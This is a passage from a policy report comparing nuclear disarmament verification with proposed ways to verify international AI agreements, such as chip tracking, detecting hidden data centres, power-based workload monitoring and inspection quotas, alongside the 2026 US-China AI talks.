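Exercises with mock warheads are good for testing procedures. Without using plutonium, a team can find out whether its seals work, whether a host's safety rules keep inspectors out at a critical moment, and whether the two sides can agree on what happened. But these exercises cannot show how often an information barrier would reject a real warhead or accept a good fake. Governments would need to test that on real weapons, and they might keep the most useful results secret.

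The case for inspectors from non-weapon states is strongest for the same procedural tasks, because they do not need to know how a bomb works to check a seal, choose a container at random or read a red or green light. NTI quotes a participant who considered the joint work with Norway proof that such countries can take part without breaching the NPT. Norway's experts helped to design an information barrier as well as use one.

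Finding a clever fake is harder because someone has to decide which attributes a real warhead must have, how much difference between two warheads is normal, and which tricks might defeat the detectors. People who have built weapons know more about all three, but Article I limits what they can explain. A mixed team could combine weapon-state expertise with members whom other countries trust, but the members from non-weapon states would still rely on their weapon-state colleagues for some judgements. Zero-knowledge methods reduce this reliance but don't remove it, because someone must still choose the reference warhead and decide which differences are significant.

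A different approach avoids looking at warheads. In January 2025, the co-chairs of a working group under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons argued that inspectors could verify disarmament without any sensitive weapons information. The IAEA would concentrate on fissile material and the plants that make it. This suits a country that gives up all its weapons, as South Africa did. It would not help much in verifying a cut from 4,000 warheads to 1,000, because the remaining weapons and their material would stay secret.

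### Russia, China and the work in 2025 and 2026

Russia and China observed the first phase of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification but did not join the second. By early 2026 the partnership had 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and France, as well as the European Union and the Vatican. At a meeting in Oslo in June 2025, members worked on papers about irreversibility and confidence in verification, and considered exercises on transporting warheads.

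Both absent powers had worked on the subject before. Russia had proposed the Trilateral Initiative and helped to build its prototype. Britain invited the weapons laboratories of China, France, Russia and the United States to a technical conference in 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. A 2016 timeline from AWE, Britain's nuclear weapons organisation, also includes an exchange with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads.

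China told NPT parties in 2025 that verification should balance credibility against the protection of sensitive information, and that the "relevant parties" should negotiate the specific measures. It did not commit to any method. Russia suspended its participation in the 2000 plutonium agreement in 2016, and in October 2025 Putin signed a law withdrawing from it.

Later that year the UN General Assembly voted by 170 to 2 to create a group of 21 technical experts on disarmament verification, as Brazil and Norway had proposed. Russia and the United States voted against, although the United States had launched the IPNDV 11 years earlier. Iran and Israel abstained. The experts will hold four two-week sessions between January 2027 and September 2029, on topics ranging from declarations and the removal of warheads to the conversion of secret material. They will serve in a personal capacity, so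 they can propose methods but cannot commit any government to using them.

Other efforts aim to train people outside the weapon states. Researchers met in Cape Town in April 2026 to discuss how to do this, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Andreas Persbo Speaks at Cape Town Workshop on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2026). Mayhew and colleagues also recommend workshops and simulations that build negotiating skills. UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026) announces that a panel of experts will present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December.

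Better methods may have only a limited effect on governments. European specialists surveyed for RUSI's *Beyond the Disarmament Impasse* identified political rather than technical obstacles as the priority for the next NPT review. The Trilateral Initiative supports that view because two governments abandoned a system that was nearly ready. Research can still shorten the delay if they change their minds, but AVNG took more than a decade to develop and never inspected a warhead under a treaty.

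A weapon state could also act without waiting for its rivals. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025) summarises a proposal by Tamara Patton and Pavel Podvig for "demonstrative verification", in which a state proves its own compliance to an international audience using open data, a detailed protocol and perhaps independent observers. The United States, for example, could let observers follow some of its roughly 2,000 retired warheads through dismantlement. It dismantled 69 warheads in 2023, and at that rate dismantling all the retired ones would take almost 30 years.

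## How AI agreements could be verified, 2023 to 2026

Inspectors checking an AI system would have a problem similar to that of warhead inspectors, who have to recognise a warhead without learning its design. An AI model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and a rival who copied the weights would have the model. No treaty provides for inspections of AI systems yet, so the evidence comes from proposals, laboratory tests and precedents in other fields.

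### What an agreement might limit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists rules that states might want to check. Developers might have to test powerful models for dangerous abilities, disclose how much computing they used in training, or stop work on a model whose risks nobody can manage. An agreement could also limit military models. Under a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research.

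Many proposals measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. From October 2023 to January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that would ban runs above a fixed size. Their limits vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest proposal, drafted by Scher and colleagues, would also monitor any group of chips as powerful as 16 H100s, a common data-centre chip made by Nvidia.

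All these rules would begin with declarations. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that the European Union, the United States and China already have rules under which developers report on their own systems, but that such reporting doesn't replace outside verification.

### Why verification would start with chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, in buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems. Data and algorithms fit on small storage devices, and electricity use alone doesn't reveal much because electricity has so many other uses. Few companies can make the chips. Only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them.

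Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims: that declared computing happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else of significance, and that there are no large hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat needs to defeat only the weakest check. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence: security features in chips, devices that tap data traffic, sensors that measure power or heat, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle address all four claims. States could start using the last three fairly soon, but could probably circumvent the first three, which are technical, until researchers have made much more progress.

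*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, divides verification more simply into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Audits and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic evidence under proof, and sensors and secure chips under infrastructure. The researchers consider the three approaches complementary and some methods more mature than others.

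| Check | What it can detect | What it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to site | Chips diverted to undeclared sites | Who owns the chips and where they are | Inspectors could begin counting now |
| Searching for undeclared data centres | Large hidden sites | Other customers' activities, if inspectors see power records | Works for most large sites that nobody has tried to hide |
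| Monitoring declared chips | Training disguised as other work | The timing and scale of a company's work, or its code and data | Prototypes |
| Re-running samples of work | False accounts of a training run | Weights, data and code | Needs research and a data centre both sides trust |
| On-site inspection | Missing chips, hidden rooms and tampering | Layout and equipment | Ready if the host consents |
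| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Unrelated secrets that staff know | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |

### Tracking chips and finding hidden sites

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose relying more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres, partly because several data centres can train one model together. A state would declare its chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to check that none were removed. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

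Inspectors could check a random sample of chips on each visit rather than every chip. Suppose a state has secretly removed 1,000 of the 100,000 chips it declared at a site. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 chips have been removed, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips to raise it to 95 per cent again.

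Chips could also report their own location. Servers at known places would send a chip signals and time its replies to estimate how far away it was. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think this method probably needs more secure chips than those now in use.

Chips sold before an agreement are harder to account for than new ones. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Negotiators of a fissile material treaty have the same difficulty with plutonium made long ago. Even tracking new exports strains existing agencies. According to IAPS's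 *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the American bureau that enforces export controls had a relatively small budget and outdated technology in July 2026.

Whether inspectors can find a hidden data centre depends mainly on its size. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled equipment like that found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. A satellite-image analysis program described by Koopmanschap and Barten recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

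Power records could help confirm a suspicion, but a constant 10-megawatt load might also come from a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. A government could also build a site underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

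### Confirming what declared chips compute

Chips look the same whether they are training a new model or using an existing one to answer customers' questions, which is called inference. Many proposals limit only training, so inspectors would need to tell the two apart. Training includes an extra step to compute how the model's weights should be adjusted. This step takes about twice as much calculation as producing an answer and changes the chips' pattern of power use.

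Rahman and Tajdari's program distinguishes AI training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power and memory use. It was 98.2 per cent accurate across nine types of chip. They then devised 20 ways to disguise training, such as mixing it with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Although the program had no earlier examples of these disguises, it detected at least 90 per cent of the training under 15 of them, but only 43 to 87 per cent in the hardest cases.

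A dishonest owner could falsify readings that come from the chip itself, so Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power supply. A program used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy when tested on AI models it had not seen before. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, concludes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. The findings probably differ because Gargiulo's probe took ten million readings a second from one chip, whereas a site's electricity meter shows little more than high, steady demand.

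The best published result is in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson recorded the supply current during permitted work and had a program flag anything that didn't match. On one Nvidia H200 chip, the program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

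The method depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the roughly half-hour of data that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chip did during the recording. The test also used a small model on a single chip and produced only one false alarm. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands at once.

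Inspectors could also monitor the data that enters and leaves a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which devices on every external cable would turn the traffic into short digital fingerprints called hashes. The owner would keep the data and the inspector would receive only the hashes. The inspector could later pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the owner had misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

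The design addresses the dispute over who could trust the measuring equipment, which troubled the Trilateral Initiative. A splitter in the optical cable would let the owner see everything sent to the inspector, so the two sides would not need to trust the same processor. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to send out the results of hidden training, but would not prevent the training itself. A government could still use the trained model inside the site, or carry it out on a disk if the guards were lax.

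Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that requires no access to code. Inspectors would confirm that each group of, say, 128 chips had fast internal connections but only slow ones to the rest of the data centre. The slow links could carry text answers but not the constant updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. The method would need only minor changes to existing technology. A cheat could install hidden cables or use training methods that exchange less data, and researchers are improving those methods.

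Security features inside chips could give the most precise record of what the chips ran, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would stop a determined government. Researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Re-running samples of declared work

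A developer could save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. An inspector would choose one at random, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data and code, and check whether the result was close to the next saved copy. A large mismatch would suggest that the developer had lied about the data, the code or the amount of computing used.

Checking AI training by repeating part of it need not be prohibitively expensive. Repeating 1 per cent of a run on 100,000 chips would take 1,000 similar chips about as long as the original run, so inspectors could keep up with training using a much smaller data centre.

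The harder problem is that the inspector's computers would need the developer's weights, data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. The developer would have to control what left the building, while the inspector controlled the machines inside. Scher and Thiergart call such jointly trusted computing "a tall order". A cheat might also construct data and code that passed the test even though the claimed training never took place, and researchers don't yet have a complete defence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly optimistic overall, finding that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new infrastructure.

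Cryptography might reduce how much a developer has to reveal. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without disclosing a model's weights or data. But proving that one training run followed the rules does not show that there were no other runs, so states would still need to count chips and account for their computing time.

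### Inspectors and insiders

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors can count chips, examine cables, compare a building with its plans and check that nobody has tampered with the cameras. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests keeping auditors permanently at some AI companies, as the nuclear regulator has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Occasional visits are easier to evade because an operator can pause, move or delete a program before the inspectors arrive.

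Staff may know about activities that inspectors cannot see. Baker and colleagues found that OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini. Projects of that size are hard to keep secret. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers asylum and financial rewards. An American programme pays people who report financial misconduct 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

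According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 staff of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. But signing a public letter is much safer than exposing a secret government project. A state could also restrict such a project to a small, closely watched team, and it will need fewer people as AI systems do more of the research. Interviews can reveal inconsistencies between colleagues' accounts, but lie detectors are too unreliable to establish which account is true. Limiting the questions to agreed topics would help protect unrelated secrets.

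Bans on research would be the hardest to verify. Scher catalogues 28 possible measures, including search warrants, sting operations and AI programs that review a company's code for forbidden work. But about half of the technical innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Researchers often need larger experiments to test whether an idea works in a full-sized model, and those would be easier to detect.

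### How long a large training run takes

The time available to inspectors depends on how quickly a state could finish a prohibited run. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

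The table shows how this changes with the number of chips. The last column gives the chance that an inspector who visits a site every 90 days would be there at some point during the run. The row for ten linked sites assumes that slower connections reduce efficiency to 30 per cent.

| Chips | Length of a 10²⁶ FLOP run | Chance of a visit to a given site during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 100% |
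| 100,000 | 29 days | 32% |
| 200,000 | 14 days | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 3% |
| 100,000 across ten sites | 39 days | 43% |

Inspectors would have to visit the 100,000-chip site at least every four weeks to be sure of arriving during the run. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about the same interval. With a million chips, inspectors would have to come every three days. Even then, an operator could pause the run for each visit. Sensors and records that the operator can't alter would be more useful than frequent visits, because inspectors could examine them afterwards. But the model might already be finished by the time they found the violation.

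Splitting the run among ten sites would be more useful for cheating if the sites were hidden. Each would have 10,000 chips, about the size at which sites start to become hard to detect by satellite, and the run would take only ten days longer. Splitting it among ten declared sites would be a poor way to cheat, since inspectors would have ten places to find evidence.

Small uncertainties also add up across data centres. If sensors left 5 per cent of the work at a 100,000-chip data centre unexplained, that share would take 579 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Twenty such data centres could together reach it in 29 days, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained work across a whole country. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses part of this problem by deriving an upper bound on how much hidden computing is consistent with a given power record. The treaty's computing limit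 matters even more. If it were 10²⁴ FLOP, the whole data centre would reach it in seven hours, and the unexplained 5 per cent would reach it in less than six days.

### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than the problems nuclear arms control has managed. States would need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and an initial verification system whose gaps they could close quickly if they decided to. The comparison works better for chips, which are physical, countable and possible for only a few companies to make, than for what the chips produce.

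Nuclear accounting depends on material that leaves one place turning up somewhere else. A state that hands over eight kilograms of plutonium no longer has them, but a state that deletes a model may have kept any number of copies, which no measurement at the original site would reveal. Inspectors can try to account for the chip time used to train a model, but once the weights exist, a state may be able to use them with far fewer chips than training required. AI systems that do research can be copied too, and Scher notes that smaller ones can run on consumer hardware. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, whereas a calculation may leave little evidence once someone has erased the records.

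The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, but the computing needed for a given AI ability falls as algorithms improve. If it halves every year, a treaty limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ in less than seven years to keep the same ability out of reach. At that level, 100 chips in a shipping container could complete a prohibited run in 289 days. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect searches for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking or monitoring of declared sites does. Baker and colleagues think verification probably cannot keep any particular ability out of reach forever but could give governments time to prepare defences.

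Civil and military uses are also harder to separate with AI than with nuclear material. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so finding it in an unexpected place is suspicious in itself. The same AI chips can serve a chatbot or a weapons laboratory, and one model may be useful to both. Cankaya and colleagues consider computing power much more dual-use than fissile material. If an agreement exempted military data centres, a state could move a prohibited run into one of them. An agreement that covered them would still miss some military AI, because a model built for a narrow task may need too little computing for inspectors to notice.

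## Whether AI verification could bind the United States and China equally

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China has agreed to let anyone inspect its AI data centres. They have agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about accidents. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, dates the decision to reopen talks to a May summit in Beijing. Officials held a first session in September alongside trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

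Xi visited Washington later that month. Afterwards the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the Chinese statement gives few details. Neither that article nor the Chinese summary in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) mentions inspections. Like a hotline, the channel lets each government tell the other about an incident but gives neither a way to check what it is told.

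### What the November talks produced

The November exchange produced little that either government has made public. On 10 November US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the two countries had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Sputnik reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an American audience the channel would let either country warn the other promptly of a serious incident. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In a Caixin opinion article on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the next formal round as due that month and wanted it to cover what developers must do before they release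 a system.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) reports that Trump vowed that day to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safety rules, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's vow. No published text sets out the rules.

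China has been more supportive of international rules, though no more specific about how to verify compliance. Its foreign ministry said in September that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and that China would keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua. Beijing risks little by taking this position as long as no UN body has the power to inspect data centres.

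The most detailed agenda comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account that had spoken to people close to the negotiations. The post proposed that the two countries define a "major risk" and agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens to a government that fails to report one. Consequences for failing to report would make the duty binding to a degree. But each government would still be reporting on itself, and a laboratory that lost control of a secret model could stay silent.

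The two governments also lack a shared definition of superintelligence. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that they had discussed it but, according to BigGo Finance, did not define it. Inspectors cannot check a limit on superintelligence until the limit is stated in measurable terms, such as an amount of computing.

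### Unequal terms already in place

Existing AI law leaves out the activities that great powers most want to hide. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems built or used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention has no inspectors, and parties report to a conference on what they have done.

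These exclusions are formally equal, because Luxembourg may use them as freely as the United States, but they hide much more in a country with a large military AI programme. Most developers covered by the EU law are private companies selling products, so the exclusions do not defeat the law's main purpose. The same exclusions would do much more to undermine a treaty meant to reassure governments about each other's most powerful systems.

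American export controls already provide some verification, but only in one direction. The US Commerce Department sends officers abroad to check that buyers use controlled goods, including chips, as they promised, while Chinese officers have no right to inspect American data centres that use the same chips. China's commerce ministry has to arrange the American visits to Chinese buyers. Under a US policy of October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, the department starts to restrict the buyer's access to American goods, and after another 60 days it can impose much tighter restrictions.

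Washington can defend one-sided checks on exported chips as a condition of sale, since buyers who dislike them can buy elsewhere. That defence is weaker when few other companies sell comparable chips. The checks can also make buyers suspicious of the technology that a treaty would need. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China might have been more receptive to a tracking device that both governments had designed and installed in their own data centres.

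### Who would be inspected most

The United States has far more computing power than China. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the survey covered only a tenth to a fifth of world capacity and both countries have built a great deal since. If those shares hold for the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch has counted worldwide, about 15 million are in the United States, 3 million in China and 2 million elsewhere.

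Suppose a treaty covered all these chips and inspectors visited every group of 100,000 once every four weeks, about the time such a group needs for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They would make about 2,000 visits a year in the United States, 400 in China and 260 in all other countries combined. That is somewhat more than the number of inspections the IAEA carried out worldwide in 2018. The distribution would be almost the reverse of that under nuclear safeguards, which fall far more heavily on Japan than on the United States.

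The treaty's threshold would change how the burden of verification is distributed. If the treaty covered only sites with at least 100,000 chips, the burden would fall mostly on American companies, and a country with fewer advanced chips could avoid it by building many smaller sites. A threshold of 16 chips, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would cover universities and small companies in dozens of countries. The treaty could reduce both problems by adding up each country's capacity and then inspecting its larger sites more often. It would also need to count computing power instead of chips, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones.

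### Rules that apply to everyone

Basing each country's duties on computing power would avoid the NPT's permanent division between countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 and countries that had not. The EU AI Act already does something similar for companies, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, wherever the developer is based. The United States would have to accept most of the inspections. A leading state could still escape by bargaining for a threshold just above its own largest projects, or by waiting until better algorithms let it build the same model with less computing power. The parties would therefore need a way to lower the threshold that no single party could veto.

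A ban on self-judged exclusions would rule out both the national security clause in the American Additional Protocol and laws like section 307, which lets the president refuse chemical weapons inspections. The leading states would lose their last protection for a site whose existence is secret. They might accept a narrower rule that let a government keep inspectors out of a site but required it to count the site as running prohibited work all year. A closed site with 100,000 chips would then use up the equivalent of more than twelve runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. This rule would discourage exclusions without exposing what happens inside the site, but it would not cover sites that the government never declared.

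Military data centres need a separate procedure, because exempting them would repeat the gap that paragraph 14 leaves for naval fuel. Under managed access, inspectors could stay outside the computer halls. They would measure the power supply, count the external cables and check that no equipment left, much as UN experts suggested for naval fuel plants. Even these readings could reveal unusual activity at a military command before an operation. The inspectorate could keep the readings sealed for several months, though a longer delay would give a cheat more time to use a forbidden model. An army could also mix prohibited training with permitted secret work, and inspectors outside the building might not be able to tell the two apart.

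### Random selection or equal quotas

Inspectors could choose sites at random, with each unit of computing power equally likely to be selected regardless of country. This would prevent what happens in the nuclear-weapon states, where the IAEA selects very few of the plants on offer. Equal quotas, as under New START, would instead give the United States and China the same number of visits to each other's sites. Each could then respond to obstruction by obstructing the other's inspectors.

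The table compares three rules using the rough chip totals above. Each visit covers a different group of 100,000 chips.

| Rule | Visits in the United States | Visits in China | Share of US capacity visited | Share of Chinese capacity visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 visits drawn at random by computing power | 75 | 15 | 50% | 50% |
| The same draw, with a limit of 20 visits per country | 20 | 15 | 13% | 50% |
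| 18 visits each, as under New START | 18 | 18 | 12% | 59% |

Equal quotas would therefore expose about five times as large a share of China's capacity. China would have reason to object, even though the rule sounds fair and protected the United States and Russia well when their arsenals were similar. The limit in the second row works like the one on chemical plant inspections, but would benefit the United States instead of China.

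The purely random draw treats the two countries most evenly per chip, but American companies would have to host five times as many visits. A government could weaken the draw by leaving sites off the list or lobbying for a limit. Companies can also move work abroad. If quotas covered only sites on a country's own territory, an American company could avoid them by using its data centre in the Gulf, and a Chinese company by renting chips in Malaysia. The treaty could count chips by who controls them, but host countries would then have to admit inspectors, as Belgium and Italy did under the INF Treaty. A new treaty could also give host countries inspection rights, which the INF Treaty did not.

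### Who inspects and who sees the evidence

An international inspectorate would address the complaint that outsiders had to take New START's results on trust, and it would let smaller countries take part without running their own inspection teams. But a leading state would have to admit people from many countries to buildings that hold very valuable secrets, and an inspector who learned how a company trains its models could later work for a competitor. The inspectorate would probably also have trouble hiring, because many of the people who can recognise a disguised training run already work for the companies it would inspect.

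Powerful states can also weaken an inspectorate by withholding money, as the OPCW's shortfall in November 2026 showed. A charge on chips would make the inspectorate less dependent on government contributions. At €7 per chip a year, 20.2 million chips would raise about €141 million, roughly the IAEA's regular safeguards budget in 2018. The charge is very small compared with the $30,000 price of an H100. If the few companies that make advanced chips collected several years' payments at the time of sale, a government could not easily stop the money during a dispute, though it could still deny visas or reject individual inspectors.

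Sharing detection data would address the old imbalance in satellites and intelligence. The nuclear test ban's monitoring network gives every signatory the same recordings, and an AI agency could do the same with satellite images of large sites and records of chip sales. The United States would lose part of its intelligence lead and reveal more of its own infrastructure to rivals. It could share routine images and keep its best evidence to itself, as the test ban treaty also allows. The planned incident channel would share much less. As the two governments have described it, warnings would pass only between Washington and Beijing, although a dangerous model could spread through computers anywhere.

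### Settling national laws first

Congress passed section 307 eighteen months after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, when other members had little leverage left. An AI treaty could require each government to submit its implementing law before ratifying, and let the other parties object if the law conflicted with the treaty. This would be awkward for legislatures that dislike foreign review of their laws, and could delay the treaty by years. Negotiators would also have to avoid the test ban treaty's mistake of letting any one of 44 named states keep it out of force. They might require ratification only by the United States, China, and enough other states to cover a certain share of the world's computing power.

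A treaty cannot stop a later Congress from passing a law that lets the United States refuse inspectors. But it could make the consequences automatic, for instance by suspending a country's right to inspect others if it has such a law.

According to Yuyuan Tantian, a California state senator suggested that the state could act before the federal government and build trust. California already has a safety law for companies that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP. State rules might provide useful experience with private developers, but California cannot make a treaty with China or open federal laboratories to inspectors.

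### Why a leading state might refuse

Daley argues that better monitoring can expose more secrets, so a more accurate sensor does not necessarily make a treaty easier to accept. The reading that reveals a violation may also show a rival how the work is done. Some evidence from AI supports this. In 2019 Lejla Batina and colleagues worked out the structure of small neural networks from the electromagnetic signals of the chips running them. Probes that can distinguish training from other work take similarly detailed readings.

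The former American officials interviewed by Chow defend the AI talks partly because they could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which would give Chinese officials good reason to say less. The two countries also have different things to hide. American companies have more computing power and guard their methods closely. China may want to conceal how short of chips it is, much as Khrushchev feared that inspectors would find his country weaker than it claimed. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that either country would refuse inspections if they could reveal enough to make breaking the agreement worthwhile for the other.

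The United States can also slow China's AI industry without a treaty, by restricting chip exports, and this doesn't require opening American sites to inspectors. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened those restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the dispute as unresolved. A China Daily editorial called it contradictory to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. If China accepted limits on its computing while the export controls stayed in place, it could be locked into second place. Pakistan makes the same objection to a fissile material treaty that ignores existing stocks.

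The type of limit affects who loses most. An equal ceiling on each country's total computing power would bind the United States first and could force it to switch off chips. An equal ceiling on the size of a single training run would be easier for the United States to accept, since American companies could use their spare chips for permitted work. The companies would keep earning money from those chips, so the commercial gap with China would remain.

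### Fear, reciprocity and staged access

Fear of a shared danger is the best reason to think that the two governments might accept more than they have so far. Bessent's incident channel and the Chinese agenda are both based on the assumption that a serious accident in one country could harm the other. A state that successfully cheated on a nuclear agreement gained a weapon it could control, but a state that secretly built an AI system its developers could not control could be among the first victims, so it has less to gain from cheating.

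This argument works only on leaders who believe they might lose control. A government confident in its own engineers would see a forbidden training run as an advantage. Fear was not enough to produce an agreement in 1946, when both sides understood what atomic bombs could do but still preferred their own plans. A severe accident might change more minds than a forecast, but it could also persuade each government that it needed the most powerful defensive systems before its rival had them.

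Reciprocity reduces the danger of exposure because governments that let each other inspect similar sites learn similar things, and each can stop if the other takes advantage. Reciprocal missile inspections worked well until 2022, when Russia decided that the exchange had become unequal. Chip controls could cause a similar dispute over AI, for instance if Washington refused visas to Chinese inspectors who worked for restricted companies.

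Staged access would let the two governments start with the measures that expose the least. They could first report incidents, then declare their largest sites, then let inspectors count chips, and only later allow checks on the work done with those chips. Arms control developed in a similar way, from satellites under SALT I to inspections inside missile bases. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing research institute, told ABC News that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

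That took 16 years, from 1972 to 1988, and the gap between declared and actual AI capability could widen greatly in a tenth of that time. A staged plan can also stop at its first stage, as the voluntary nuclear offers of 1967 largely did. Fixed dates for each stage would reduce this risk, especially if other countries' duties began only after the leading states had met theirs.

### Giving the leading states a special status

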